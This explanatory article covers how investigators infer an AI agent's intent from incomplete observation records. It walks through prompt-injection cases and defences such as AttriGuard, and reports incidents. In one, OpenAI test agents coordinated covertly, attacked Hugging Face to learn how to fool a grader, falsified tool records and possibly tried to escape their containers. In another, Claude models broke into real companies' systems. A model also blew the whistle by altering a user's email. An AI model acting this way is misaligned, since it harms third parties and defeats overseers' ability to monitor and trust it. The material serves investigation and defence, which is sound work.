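# Inferring an AI agent's intent when monitors cannot see what the agent observed

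## Why an agent's intent depends on what it observed

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a web browser or an email account, and reading what they return. When an agent does something harmful or odd, the people responsible for it have to work out what it was trying to do. This is difficult because an agent acts on text it has just read, and the people judging it often have a log of its actions without that text. An *observation* is anything the agent read before acting, including its instructions, web pages, tool outputs and messages from other agents. The *observation record* is the stored copy of those observations.

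Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's inbox. According to the log, the assistant opened the unread messages, emailed a supplier contract to an address outside the company, and returned a summary. The log contains the name of each tool, its arguments and the time, but not the text of the messages the assistant opened.

Several different events could have produced the same log entry. The last message the assistant opened may have come from the user's lawyer, who was travelling, wrote from a private account and needed the contract before a noon call. Sending it would then have been helpful, if slightly presumptuous, since the user had asked only for a summary. The message may instead have been a newsletter from a stranger, with a line in white text telling AI assistants to forward any contract to that address. In that case, somebody used the assistant to steal a document.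 Or there may have been no message about the contract at all, and the assistant attached the wrong file, followed a standing instruction the user has never seen, or pursued an aim that nobody gave it.

### The loop of observing, reasoning and acting

*You Told Me to Do It* (2026), a study of how instructions in software documentation lead agents to leak private data, describes an agent's work as a cycle of three stages: observe, reason, act. The email assistant reads a message, works out a next step (often in written reasoning, its *chain of thought*) and calls a tool. Whatever the tool returns is the next thing it reads. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, put the cycle into symbols. Before step t, the agent's context is

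Hₜ = (T, A₁ … Aₜ₋₁, O₁ … Oₜ₋₁)

where T is the user's task, the A terms are past actions and the O terms are the observations that those actions produced. The model then draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on this context: Aₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ). The symbol π, the policy, stands for the model's way of turning contexts into actions. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on making agents robust to manipulation, also counts as context the menu of tools and the system prompt, which usually holds standing instructions from the *operator*, the person or organisation that configures and runs the agent.

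An action log holds only the A terms, so an investigator who has nothing else must explain a choice without most of what it depended on. In the formula, the lawyer's request and the planted line differ only in one of the O terms. The policy is the same because the model is the same.

An attacker who can write into an O term can therefore steer the agent without touching the model. In this attack, called *prompt injection*, text planted in material the agent reads redirects it away from its user's task. In an example from He and colleagues, which is close to the contract case, an assistant summarising unread mail reads a crafted message that tells it to forward the user's passport number. Such attacks work because language models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text in the same context. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), current defences reduce this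 weakness but do not remove it. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails built to manipulate both the human reader and the reader's AI assistant.

Planted text can be invisible to a person looking at the same document as the agent. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes giving two assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz with five printed questions and asking for worked answers. One version of the file also contained a sixth problem that software could extract but that did not appear on the rendered page. Both assistants solved it. A teacher checking the answer sheet against the printed quiz would have thought the extra answer was made up.

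Telling agents to ignore every instruction they find in their observations would not solve the problem, because some are legitimate. *RAISED* gives the example of a website that asks for a code sent to the user's inbox. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives a harder case, in which an email says that a department head has approved a refund. The approval may be real or forged, and the agent often has no evidence to tell which when it has to decide.

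Their experiment is directly relevant to the contract case. They wrote 4,200 pairs of professional emails, each pair identical except for one clause. One email falsely claimed that company policy had already authorised the assistant to reply, and the other merely said that an automated reply would be fine. When the user had asked only for a summary, the correct behaviour was to send nothing. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, replied to 54.0% of the emails with the false claim and 49.8% of those without it. A version trained to resist prompt injection replied more often, to 88.2% and 85.1%. These results are weak evidence about how often a current assistant would release a contract, because the model is older and its replies were harmless acknowledgements. They are better evidence that an agent can overstep its task without being deceived, so an unauthorised email does not by itself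 indicate an attacker.

### Who sees which part

The contract case involves at least six parties, and each has a different view of the loop.

| Party | Normally sees | Normally does not see |
|---|---|---|
| User | The request, the final answer, sometimes a trace of the steps | The operator's system prompt; hidden text in documents |
| Operator | Its own system prompt and the logs it chose to keep | The conversation as it happens; how the developer trained the model |
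| Developer, who trained the model | The model and its training; usage data where its terms allow | The operator's business and the reasons behind its instructions |
| Outside victim (here the supplier, whose prices have leaked) | The effect | Almost everything else, sometimes including the fact that an AI was involved |
| Monitor, a person or program judging the agent while it runs | Whatever feed the operator or developer supplies | The rest of the context |
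| Investigator, who judges afterwards | Whatever records survive | Whatever nobody stored |

Some of these gaps are deliberate. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, tells the model to assume by default that the operator is not taking part live and that the user may be unable to see the operator's instructions. Such instructions are *hidden context*, meaning part of the agent's input that a given overseer cannot see. A business may have good reasons to keep them hidden. But if the operator in the contract case had told the assistant to copy all contracts to an outside archive, the user would think the assistant was leaking documents when it was doing the job the operator gave it.

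Other gaps come from what products display. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed the public documentation of 30 deployed agents. Ten gave detailed traces of their actions with visible reasoning, six showed summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces, and twelve offered either no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user hit a rate limit. For 21 of the 30, the survey found no documentation that they tell users or third parties by default that they are dealing with an AI. When a business builds its own agent on another company's platform, neither can fully see what the other contributed. The survey did not test the products, so some may record more than their documentation describes.

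### Intent as a goal combined with beliefs

An agent's *intent* here means the outcome it chose its action to bring about, given what it believed. This definition involves both a goal and a set of beliefs, and the same action can come from very different combinations of the two. An assistant that wants to help the user might send the contract because it believes the lawyer is asking for it, or because it believes a planted line is part of its instructions. The goal is the same in both cases, but the beliefs differ, and they come largely from what the assistant observed.

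*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) uses "intention" in a similarly restricted sense, to mean the state of the world that an agent plans towards. In an older style of AI, programmers explicitly coded an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions, so an inspector could read them directly. Machine-learned agents plan implicitly, so an inspector has to infer all three.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a formal definition made for such systems. In its simplest form, an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would have made the other action just as good for the agent. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If the money were coming anyway, Bob would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If the car were doomed anyway, he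 would still light the fire, so he did not intend to destroy it. The full version compares expected utilities:

EU(π) ≤ EU*(π′)

The left side is the utility the agent expects from the policy π that it followed. The right side is the utility it expects from an alternative policy π′ if a chosen set of outcomes still happens as it would have under π. If the inequality holds, those outcomes were the reason for preferring π to π′. The set must be minimal, which excludes side effects, and the definition fixes outcomes only in the circumstances where the agent meant to cause them, which excludes lucky accidents.

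Both expectations are based on the agent's own beliefs about the world. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with an old philosophical example. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted to kill his uncle and did, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he did not know who the pedestrian was.

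In the contract example, the alternative action is to return the summary and send nothing, and the outcome in question is that the person at the outside address has the document. In the lawyer's version, sending nothing would have served just as well if the lawyer already had the contract, so the assistant intended the lawyer to have it. If a thief had forged the lawyer's message, the assistant would be in Louis's position. It would have intended the lawyer to have the contract, not the thief who received it.

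In the case of the planted instruction, the assistant would have had nothing left to do if the contract had already reached the address, so by this definition it intended that delivery too. That seems right, since the assistant did not send the email by accident, but then asking whether it "meant to send the contract" cannot separate helpfulness from hijacking. The definition also treats every necessary step of a successful plan as intended, so the useful question is what goal the delivery served. Suppose the inbox had also held a note from the lawyer saying the call was off. An assistant acting for the lawyer would have withheld the contract, while one obeying the planted instruction would still have sent it.

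In the version where no message mentioned the contract, the test can show whether the assistant attached it by mistake. An assistant that meant to send the summary but attached the contract instead would still have sent the email if the recipient already had the contract. If it would not have sent the email, it was trying to deliver the contract, and that aim came from somewhere other than the inbox.

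Nobody can look up an assistant's utilities, so Ward and colleagues supplement their utility-based definition of intent with a behavioural one, which guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes. They prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that chooses the best policy under every such change and departs from an alternative only when doing so is strictly better. When they asked GPT-4 whether to chew aspirin during a suspected heart attack, it told the user to call for help. When told that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended to get help to the user.

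In another trial by Ward and colleagues, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that the model had intended to teach the user about explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. The model may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the word appeared, or it may have understood all along and weighed helpfulness against harm differently under the new wording. The behaviour therefore fits a change in either the model's beliefs or its goals. The method also assumes that the observer's understanding of the situation matches the agent's. An investigator without a record of what the agent observed cannot check that assumption, and may be running the test on an inbox the assistant never saw.

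### Four grades of fault

Criminal law does more than separate intended from unintended results. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) draws on the Model Penal Code, a 1962 template for American criminal statutes that distinguishes purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. A person acts with purpose when they aim for a result, and with knowledge when they are practically certain it will follow, whether or not they want it. Bob acted with purpose towards the insurance money and with knowledge towards Alice's car. The definition in Ward and colleagues covers only purpose, so an agent may have fully foreseen an outcome that fails their test. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) defines recklessness as conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Negligence is the lesser fault of failing to take due care.

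On this scale, the assistant acted with purpose if it sent the contract so that an outsider would have it. It acted with knowledge if it was carrying out some other task and regarded the leak as a certain side effect. If it had read a warning that the sender was unverified and went ahead anyway, that looks like recklessness. If it never considered the risk, although a careful assistant would have checked the address, that looks like negligence. A single observation can change the grade. For example, a mail program might show the "unverified sender" warning in the user's window but leave it out of the text passed to the assistant. The assistant then didn't disregard the warning, because it never saw it, and the fault lies with whoever built the connection.

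These grades describe the agent's conduct, but an AI system is not a legal person, so any liability has to fall on people. The agent's grade still matters to their liability. *Towards Responsible AI* argues that manufacturers should be held to a higher standard when their agents cause harm intentionally than when they cause it negligently or by accident. *Operational Agency* (2026) treats the goal built into a system as evidence of its makers' state of mind, following the established legal practice of inferring intent from objective signs of purpose. A narrow harmful goal suggests specific intent, while a broad one such as maximising engagement at all costs may suggest recklessness or negligence. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) finds that negligence by users is hard to establish because the harm must be foreseeable, though this should get easier as agents' typical behaviour becomes common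 knowledge.

### Whether a model can intend anything

Many people will object that a language model has no intentions to infer. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has warned against using words like "believes", "knows" and "intends" to describe such systems, and the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal article on identifying AI agents for liability purposes, sets out the worry this way: punishment works on people because it frustrates their desires and causes fear and pain, and AI agents have no desires and feel no fear or pain.

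The article uses such words in a purely behavioural sense. An agent has a goal if it behaves in complex ways that tend to bring about a particular state of affairs, whether or not it feels like anything to have that goal. Chiappetta and Mahari likewise define intentionality as a profile of behaviour. They propose scoring it on dimensions such as foresight and persistence, though nobody has yet validated the scores. On this view, a statement about intent is a prediction about what the agent would do if conditions changed. For example, saying that the assistant intended the lawyer to have the contract means predicting that it would resend the email if it bounced, use a corrected address if the lawyer supplied one, and stop if the lawyer replied that the file had arrived. The word is useful to an investigator because these predictions can turn out to be false.

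Ward and colleagues concede that their behavioural test may ascribe intent to any system that adapts when its circumstances change, including many simple machines. They hold that the label fits better the more a system behaves as if it consistently pursues a goal, and they admit that a language model's answers can change with small differences in wording. How well the label fits a given agent is therefore partly an empirical question, and the agent's own account cannot settle it. After Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed their conduct largely to a false belief that the targets were simulated. Anthropic later regretted basing that interpretation on the models' own statements.

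## Checking what the record contains and what it lacks

An agent's own account cannot settle what it was trying to do, so an investigator starts with the record of what the agent read. The investigator lists every channel through which text could have reached the agent and marks each one as recorded, partly recorded, unrecorded or unreliable. They then estimate *coverage*, the share of the agent's relevant activity that the surviving records contain.

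For the email assistant in the contract case, the channels are the operator's system prompt, the tool descriptions, the user's request, the messages and attachments it opened, any notes it kept from earlier sessions, and whatever else its tools returned. A channel counts as recorded only if somebody stored the text in the form the agent received. The user's mailbox is a partial record because it holds the emails but not the text that the mail program extracted and passed to the assistant. A channel is unreliable if someone, possibly the agent itself, could have changed the stored copy. The list should start from what the agent was able to reach, because an investigator who starts from the log files will miss any channel that nobody logged.

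### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a secret string called the flag. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found they could leave messages in the cache of a software repository they all used. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

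METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of three outsiders. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw chains of thought, and a copy of the main message board containing more than 70,000 messages and files. Applying the four marks to what METR reports gives this list:

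| Channel | Mark | What the investigators had |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | Recorded | The transcripts |
| Web pages, files and command outputs | Partly recorded, unreliable in places | The transcripts, with some segments missing |
| Main message board | Recorded, with a small doubt about alteration | A copy that OpenAI made on 20 July |
| Other message areas in the same repository | Partly recorded | Whatever the transcripts happened to show |
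| Outside services where agents swapped files | Mostly unrecorded | Whatever the transcripts happened to show |
| Message boards from before 6 July | Unrecorded | One transcript; OpenAI had wiped the boards |

The record of the main board is open to doubt because agents might have altered the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. OpenAI has said that agents held administrator rights on the system running the repository by 19 July. METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw one succeed, and it considers alteration unlikely. Cotra (2026), one of the three investigators, reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that about 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified tool records, and that the investigators discovered this only on their second-to-last day.

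### Estimating coverage

Measuring how complete a set of transcripts is requires a second list of the same events, compiled separately. The investigators had such a list in the message board, because every message must have come from some agent, whether or not they held that agent's transcript.

They drew 100 messages at random from those sent between 7 and 13 July, leaving out fragments of files. An AI analyst then searched every transcript for the action that produced each message. It found the exact action for 93. For six more, it found the likely agent, or a script that an agent had left running, but not when the message was written. It could not trace the last one.

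The test yields two estimates. Agents in the dataset wrote 99 of the 100 messages, and METR concludes that these agents account for well over 95% of activity on the board. The transcripts show only 93 of the messages being written, so METR estimates that they capture a bit over 90% of activity. Investigators should keep the two figures separate, because a dataset can include nearly every agent involved and still lack the part of a transcript where one of them read the crucial message.

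With a sample of 100, the exact binomial 95% confidence interval is about 94.6% to just under 100% for the first figure and 86% to 97% for the second. The sample alone therefore doesn't quite support "well over 95%", although METR found nothing that suggests a large missing group.

The test samples what agents wrote, so it measures coverage of their actions but not of their observations, a limit that matters more for questions of intent. It cannot detect an agent that read the board and never posted, or a message sent through some other service. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that passed through the repository, a figure METR finds plausible but did not check carefully. To measure coverage of observations directly, an investigator would have to sample what the agents read, using a list kept outside the transcripts, such as a server's log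 of requests. METR built a database that matched important messages to their writers and readers, but it used the transcripts to do so, and it points out that this method could never reveal a missing transcript.

### Where the gaps fall

Some of the missing activity disappeared when an agent's container, the closed environment in which it ran, reset to an earlier state. METR estimates by a separate method that resets erased 3–4% of what these agents did after finding the board. A reset also returned the agent's memory to the earlier state. Two of the sampled messages came from one agent that had lost part of its run this way, and its chain of thought mentions messages under its name that it did not remember sending.

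What the agent read in the lost stretch can help explain what it did before the reset. Unless the agent left itself a note on the board, that material cannot directly explain anything it did afterwards, because by then the agent had lost it too.

The gaps may not be random either. METR found weak circumstantial evidence that agents caused some of the resets while trying to break out of their containers. If so, the missing 3–4% contains a disproportionate amount of the behaviour investigators would most like to see. An unknown fraction of the transcripts also end too early. In one case, a message appeared on the board two hours after its author's transcript ended.

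The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but none for single actions. This is a serious gap when inferring intent, since a message can explain an attack only if the agent read it first. The investigators estimated the missing times from moments when an agent happened to learn the real time, for instance by asking the computer for the date. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 of these known times, one by one, and predicted each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the predictions fell within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Errors were largest where known times were sparse and near the beginnings and ends of transcripts. The method is therefore good enough to order most events, but not those that happened close together where known times are sparse.

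The investigators also had no access to the main model. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of an unreleased research model, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could read what the model had done, but could not rerun it with different information to see what it would have done.

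### How the choice of transcripts shapes the findings

For their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts. OpenAI had assembled these by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems or of the vulnerabilities the agents used. The investigators tried to trace a random sample of messages to their writers. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the writers of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then tried about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them, from which it estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the activity.

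Besides the missing 70%, the record had a selection problem. Choosing transcripts by signs of intrusion selects them by outcome, so agents that read about the attack and stayed out of it are likely to drop out of the set. An investigator needs those agents for comparison, because if every transcript ends in an attack, nobody can tell whether a particular message persuaded the agents or whether they would have attacked anyway.

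For the third visit, OpenAI instead searched for any transcript from the relevant days that contained the message board's address. This search found 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. It selected agents by what they had been exposed to, regardless of what they did next, which made it possible to calculate rates. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. At least one declined after reasoning that the activity was malicious and that it should keep away.

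The larger set also has a selection effect. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but nearly all of those in the set had come across the board. The set can support claims about how agents behaved once they were in contact with one another, but it provides little evidence of how often an agent working alone would have tried something similar.

Some findings still rest on the older data. METR's conclusion that agents often recognised the attack as outside their task comes from scans of 10 to 30 transcripts, many from the set of 285. The scans are enough to show that such reasoning occurred repeatedly, but not how common it was.

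### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Early accounts of the attack, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, described its goal as stealing test solutions instead of solving the tasks. Cotra writes that she believed the same when she began. This was a sensible reading, since the agents were taking a test and broke into a company that stored material about similar tests.

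The transcripts suggested a different motive. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so most of them did not need to steal it. But they had also read the ExploitGym research paper and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through the specified vulnerability. Many had tasks that could not be solved that way. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

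The agents were wrong about the scorer. According to METR, OpenAI had never switched on a check of that kind, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. An investigator who knew how the real scorer worked, but not what the agents had read, would have found this motive hard to guess, because the attack gained them nothing they needed. The agents had an ordinary goal, a passing score, and it led them to attack another company only because of a false belief they got from a document and from other agents' messages. Hugging Face could have seen from its own servers what the agents took, but not why they thought it was useful.

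The evidence for this motive is good but not conclusive. An AI analyst read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tagged every reason they gave. It tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It also tagged 66 as wanting shared infrastructure or credentials, 25 as following another agent's assignment, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. When it had to choose one main motive per agent, it picked the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. METR did not have time to check the tags in detail, and it notes that the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want another agent's transcript to see how the scorer had treated it. Answer theft was therefore probably a real motive for a minority of the agents.

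Other parts of the account changed as more data arrived. Cotra had expected a few agents that broke out separately, or perhaps a group that one agent had started. The investigators at first took "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, for a stage in some joint project. They learned from the fuller dataset that it was an agent's name, and that it usually referred to an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments. After the second visit they were still unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. They could reconstruct it only once they had transcripts from both the agents that sent the messages and the agents that read them.

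### When AI analysts read the transcripts

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process), so three people could not have read them in six days. They had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and the agents wrote well over a thousand pages. Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". OpenAI provided the computing credits for the agents, worth about $400,000.

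One analyst left out a large amount of data when drawing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. More subtly, the analysts tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, disguising it as routine diagnostics. The analyst's write-up never clearly said that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the episode, it suggested that the first had been too harsh, since other agents had approved the change and, for all the agent knew, the project's owner might have too.

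The second analyst has a point, because what an agent believed about permission does bear on its intent. But someone who reads thousands of lines of an agent's reasoning can easily end up accepting the agent's beliefs as well as describing them. It would be safer to have one analyst describe what the agent believed, and have another, who sees the tool outputs but not the reasoning, judge what the evidence supported.

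METR warns that its anecdotes may make the agents look more innocent, or more impressive, than they were. It also could not rule out that its AI analysts deliberately deceived it, because they ran on one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It found no instance of an analyst lying but is not confident that it would have noticed one. The researchers checked samples by hand. Counts that anybody could repeat, such as the number of messages or the number of agents on the board, depend least on an analyst's judgement.

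### Objections to the scope

OpenAI set the dates and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the benchmark had contributed. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

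Critics thought this far too narrow. The agents had been using unauthorised message boards before the period the transcripts covered, and they kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after it ended. One critic argued that the investigators should have demanded records of how the coordination began, and withdrawn publicly if OpenAI refused. Others objected that OpenAI could remove material from the report before publication, and that an investigator who depends on a company for future access is not independent of it.

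The investigators replied that root causes were outside the agreed scope and that they had made this clear in the report. The report also states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. METR acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of its drafting decisions. It stands by its findings and credits OpenAI with inviting the team back twice to work on fuller data.

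The objection about origins is partly right. OpenAI says it moved to a fresh copy of the repository on 6 July, which erased the earlier messages, so the July agents could not have picked up old instructions there. The investigators also had the transcript of the agent that started the main July board. It shows the board's immediate cause, which was that the agent worked out for itself that it could use the repository to ask other agents for help. But OpenAI has also said that its agents were using such boards during training from May onwards. A habit learned in training would explain why so many agents started using the board so quickly, and the investigators had no training records to test that idea.

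### Anthropic's search for similar incidents

OpenAI's investigators knew that an incident had happened and had to find its transcripts. Anthropic instead had to find out whether its archives contained any incidents. In July 2026 it reported that it had reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents, the Claude break-ins mentioned earlier, across six runs.

The review missed a group of transcripts because Anthropic relied on an AI agent's search to identify the runs in which Claude could have had internet access, and the search overlooked a set that had it. Staff came across the set in August while gathering material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. Examining the original 141,006 runs more carefully would not have revealed this incident, because it was not among them. A coverage estimate therefore needs a second list of runs from a different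 source.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, the logs of subordinate agents and many tests unrelated to security. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

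The wider scan found the four known incidents again, which is mildly reassuring. Even if they were a random sample of all such incidents, finding all four would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a scan that catches only about half. They were not a random sample, because Anthropic already knew about them when it ran the wider scan. A stronger test would plant a few hundred altered transcripts in the archive, with the signs of internet access made fainter in some, and count how many the scan recovered. The first stage could also find only incidents that involved the internet, so the transcript of an agent that misused a company's internal files without leaving the company's network might never have reached the second stage.

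### The access METR asks for

Shortly before its work at OpenAI began, METR published a proposal for investigating serious incidents. As The Decoder reports it, independent researchers should lead these investigations or at least review them in depth, and they would need:

- the ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct what happened
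- interviews with staff
- the ability to run AI classifiers over the training data, for example to count how often similar incidents occurred in training

For the most thorough investigations, METR would add experiments that remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

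At OpenAI, the investigators eventually received a nearly complete set of transcripts for the days in question and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. The interviews were important because OpenAI's staff explained how the early set of 285 had been put together. The investigators did not get the main model or the training data. Without the model, they could not test their account of the agents' motives by changing what an agent believed about the scorer and watching whether it still attacked.

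METR's agreement with Anthropic over the four Claude incidents is broader. It runs for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It also allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with the investigators.

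## Setting out the rival explanations and what each predicts

Once investigators know which channels the record covers, they can list the explanations it leaves open. It helps to write this list before reading the transcripts closely, because people don't look for evidence against an explanation they haven't thought to question. Early accounts of the Hugging Face attack, for example, took the motive to be answer theft because that was the obvious reading.

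Five explanations cover most cases:

| Explanation | Unseen observation it requires | Other actions it predicts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent followed a legitimate instruction | A request or standing order from someone entitled to give it | It does what the instruction covers and little else; it repeats the action wherever the same order applies | The full input contains no such instruction, or its apparent author did not write it |
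| The agent followed a planted instruction | An outsider's text in something the agent opened | The action benefits the outsider; details such as an address match the text; other agents that read the text act alike | The agent had chosen the action before it read any outside material |
| The agent misread its situation | Missing, ambiguous or false information that made the action seem right | Its other steps fit the same false belief; it changes course when someone corrects it | Its reasoning shows that it knew the true facts |
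| The agent pursued its task recklessly | A sign of danger that the agent read, such as a warning | It takes shortcuts past other safeguards; it stops once the task is complete | The action did nothing for the task, or the warning never reached the agent |
| The agent pursued an aim nobody gave it | None | It seeks the same outcome during unrelated tasks, even at a cost to them, and may hide this | An instruction in the full input accounts for the action, and without it the agent acts differently |

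An action log alone can narrow this list. Suppose that assistants belonging to several unrelated users emailed contracts to the same address that morning. A mass-mailed newsletter or an operator's standing order would explain that pattern, but one user's travelling lawyer would not.

That the agent pursued an aim nobody gave it is the only explanation that requires no unseen observation, so it fits almost any action log. Establishing it takes a nearly complete record, because the investigator has to rule out the alternatives. But when half the inputs are missing, anyone defending the agent can just as easily suppose, without evidence, that one of them excused it. Until the record improves, the investigator should keep both possibilities open and give each a probability.

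The explanations can also overlap. A forged email from the lawyer is a planted instruction, and an assistant that believes it has also misread its situation. Several motives can contribute to one action. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve a company's funding email. The company's files revealed that its main client used the product for mass surveillance in Myanmar, and in 65% of runs the model blew the whistle, for instance by adding the concerns to the email. Removing the ethically troubling content cut this rate to 35%, and it fell to about 3% only when they also removed several other concerns. The reason the model gave most often was not the one with the largest effect.

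### Weakening the influence of outside content

Attribution methods try to find which part of an agent's input led to an action. AttriGuard, the system by He and colleagues, does this while the agent is running, in order to block prompt injection. It assumes that a legitimate tool call follows mainly from the user's request, with outside material supplying facts and details, while a hijacked call depends on outside material for its direction. It tests each call in four steps:

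1. The agent proposes a tool call, and AttriGuard holds it back.
2. Another model rewrites everything the agent's tools have returned. It turns structured data into ordinary sentences and commands into descriptions, so that an order to send a file becomes a remark that the text asks for a file to be sent. A stricter setting also tones down claims that an action is necessary.
3. The agent chooses its next action again, with the same task and the same past actions but the rewritten observations. Keeping the past actions fixed prevents small differences in planning from building up into a different run.
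4. AttriGuard compares the two choices. It blocks the call if the second run does not use the same tool and allows it if the arguments also match. If only the tool matches, a judge model decides whether the call still serves the user's task.

He and colleagues call the quantity they are after the control effect of the observations on a call c:

CE(c) = log p(c | H) − log p(c | H⁰)

H is the agent's real context, and H⁰ is the same context with observations that inform the agent but do not steer it. If the call's probability falls from 0.8 with H to 0.01 with H⁰, the control effect is the natural logarithm of 80, or about 4.4. These probabilities are often unavailable for commercial models, so AttriGuard checks whether the agent still makes the call in the second run.

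The main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, Slack, travel and banking tasks, with 92 user tasks and 882 attack cases. Without a defence, the two most effective of four standard attacks each succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash about 33% of the time. With AttriGuard, the success rates of all four fell to 0% on both Gemini and Llama 3.3 70B. Without an attack, the share of tasks completed with AttriGuard rose from 57.6% to 67.4% on Gemini but fell from 59.8% to 54.4% on Llama. Llama's losses were worst on long travel tasks, where its choices varied between runs for reasons unrelated to any attack.

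He and colleagues then let an automated attacker, which knew how the defence worked, make up to 200 attempts on each of 61 cases. It beat AttriGuard in four cases on Gemini and six on Llama, while three rival defences on Gemini let through between 29.5% and 82.0%. Every successful attack on AttriGuard aimed to make the agent visit a certain website. The attacker only had to mention that more information was available there for the visit to look like a sensible part of the user's task.

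An investigator could run the same test after an incident. In the contract case, the user asked only for a summary, so the lawyer's request and the planted line would both be outside content. Rewriting would weaken both, and the email would probably disappear from the second run whichever one had prompted it. That would show that something in the inbox prompted the email, but not whether the person who wrote it had any right to ask for the email. He and colleagues acknowledge this limit and exclude cases where the user hands the decision to outside content, for example by asking the agent to complete a to-do list that an attacker can edit.

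Errors also have different consequences in an investigation than in a live defence. A live defence that blocks a harmless call causes a delay, which the user can end by confirming the action. An investigator who mistakes the same call for an attack may blame an attacker who does not exist.

### Attribution across a whole run

AttriGuard treats all outside content as one block. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, look for the particular message or memory that mattered. They divide the run into components C₁, C₂ and so on, each of which is one observation or one action, and reveal them to the model in order. After each one, they measure how likely the model is to produce the action a that the agent eventually took:

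gᵢ = log p(a | C₁ … Cᵢ) − log p(a | C₁ … Cᵢ₋₁)

A large gain gᵢ means the action became much more likely when component i appeared. Within that component, the method scores each sentence by how much the action's probability drops when the sentence is removed and by how well the sentence supports the action by itself.

In one case, a user asked an assistant to read an email about a project. The email contained a planted instruction to send private address data to an outsider, and the assistant obeyed. The method gave the email the highest score of any component and ranked the planted instruction first among the email's sentences. In another case, an AI financial adviser told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The strongest influence was an earlier message in which the user said an expensive laptop had paid for itself. The agent had overgeneralised from that one story, but an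 investigator who saw only the instructions and the recommendation might suspect that it had its own agenda.

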